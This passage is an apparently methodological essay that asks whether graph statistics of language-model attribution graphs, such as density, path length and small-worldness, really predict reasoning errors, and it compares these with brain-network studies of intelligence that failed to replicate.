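Text length could also account for some of the accuracy. The transcoders that Zhao and colleagues trained allow at most 128 active features per token in each layer, so the total number of active features depends heavily on how much text the model has processed. In *CodeCircuit*, GPT-4o labels the lines, and once it marks one as violating the task's requirements, it marks every later line as wrong too. Later lines are therefore more likely to count as errors, and their graphs cover more text. Zhao and colleagues discard everything after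 the first error, but a wrong step is then always the last one they keep. Their method kept its advantage at each level of arithmetic difficulty, which makes a simple effect of problem size less likely. A baseline that used only the length of the text and the position of the step would test how much of the accuracy those two factors explain.

The weak transfer between tasks suggests that the classifiers learned patterns specific to each task. A classifier trained on GSM8K scored 45.8% on Boolean logic, slightly worse than guessing. One trained on all three tasks scored 65.2%, 90.5% and 70.6% on them, so a single classifier can learn several patterns. But there is little sign of a general graph structure that marks faulty reasoning.

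Both papers also report interventions on individual features. In one example, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. Zhao et al. set one feature associated with multiplication to zero, and the model then reached the correct answer, 147. He et al. corrected a faulty line in a binary search in the same way. These few selected examples show that a particular feature can affect an answer. They don't test whether density or path length does, because the interventions changed features rather than patterns of edges.

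To test whether the topology matters, one could compute the same graph features on random graphs that keep each graph's degrees and layer order, then train a second classifier on those features. If the classifier trained on the real graphs predicts errors better, the arrangement of their edges carries information about correctness. One could then test whether that arrangement affects the answer by cutting selected edges while keeping the number of active features as similar as possible.

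### Brain networks and intelligence

In neuroscience, a plausible link between network structure and performance has already failed to hold up in larger samples. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence* (Metzen, Stammen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early brain-imaging study of 19 people in which those with higher IQ scores had shorter average paths. Langer and colleagues (2012), using recordings of electrical activity, also reported that more intelligent people had more small-world brain networks.

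Metzen and colleagues analysed four data sets with more than 2,000 people in total. General intelligence was not significantly associated with global efficiency or small-world propensity in any of them, but it was associated with clustering in two. In *Regional, But Not Brain-Wide, Graph Theoretic Metrics Are Robustly and Reproducibly Linked*, Molloy, Taxali and colleagues (2025) studied 5,937 children and repeated the analysis in 847 adults. Small-worldness and global efficiency again had no meaningful relationship with cognitive ability. Petrova (2026) reports in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* that combining all nine whole-brain measures didn't help predict it.

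Measures of individual regions were more strongly associated with ability. Molloy and colleagues found the strongest associations for within-module degree, which describes how strongly a region connects to others in its own community. Higher values were associated with higher ability in some regions and lower ability in others, so an average over the whole brain could hide the relationship. But the evidence is mixed. Metzen and colleagues used different regional measures and found no brain area with a consistent association across their data sets.

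These studies concern functional networks in resting brains, and structural networks give a different result. Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *General cognitive function and the brain’s structural connectome*, studied the white-matter connections of 38,824 people and found that better cognitive performance went with higher global efficiency, but also with higher clustering and stronger connections on average. They used the same set of 818 connections for everyone, so efficiency varied mainly with the strength of the connections, not with which regions they joined. In the networks weighted by the estimated number of fibres, strength had a correlation of 0.80 with brain volume.

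The question remains open. *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence* (Petrova, 2026) reports on another study in which patterns of communication across the whole brain did predict cognitive ability. Also, if every healthy brain has a small-world network, that structure could be essential even though small differences in it between people don't predict intelligence.

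The association between SWI and reasoning in *Looking Inside LLMs* rests on only seven models, far fewer cases than the brain studies needed. A larger study should also check whether a baseline such as average edge strength or model size predicts performance equally well.

### When a description is enough

A graph statistic can be useful without having a causal role. Petrova reports that in the study by Molloy and colleagues, the regional measures retained 36% to 39% of the predictive power of a model that used more than 87,000 individual connections. That loss is substantial, but the measures are much easier to interpret than a table of every connection.

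Similarly, researchers could treat a sudden change in clustering after fine-tuning as a reason to inspect a model more closely, even if it didn't cause any change in behaviour. They could also use high degree to help decide which heads to ablate first. Using graph scores for pruning, as *Looking Inside LLMs* does, could also be worthwhile whatever causes the gain.

A descriptive use still needs evidence that the statistic works on new prompts and models, and that it adds information beyond measures that are easier to compute, such as output confidence or component counts. Researchers also need to recheck it after further training, since a correlation that doesn't reflect a mechanism may disappear when the model changes. The amount of computation matters too. Zhao and colleagues say their method takes too much to serve as a practical error detector, and present it as a scientific instrument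 for finding features to investigate.
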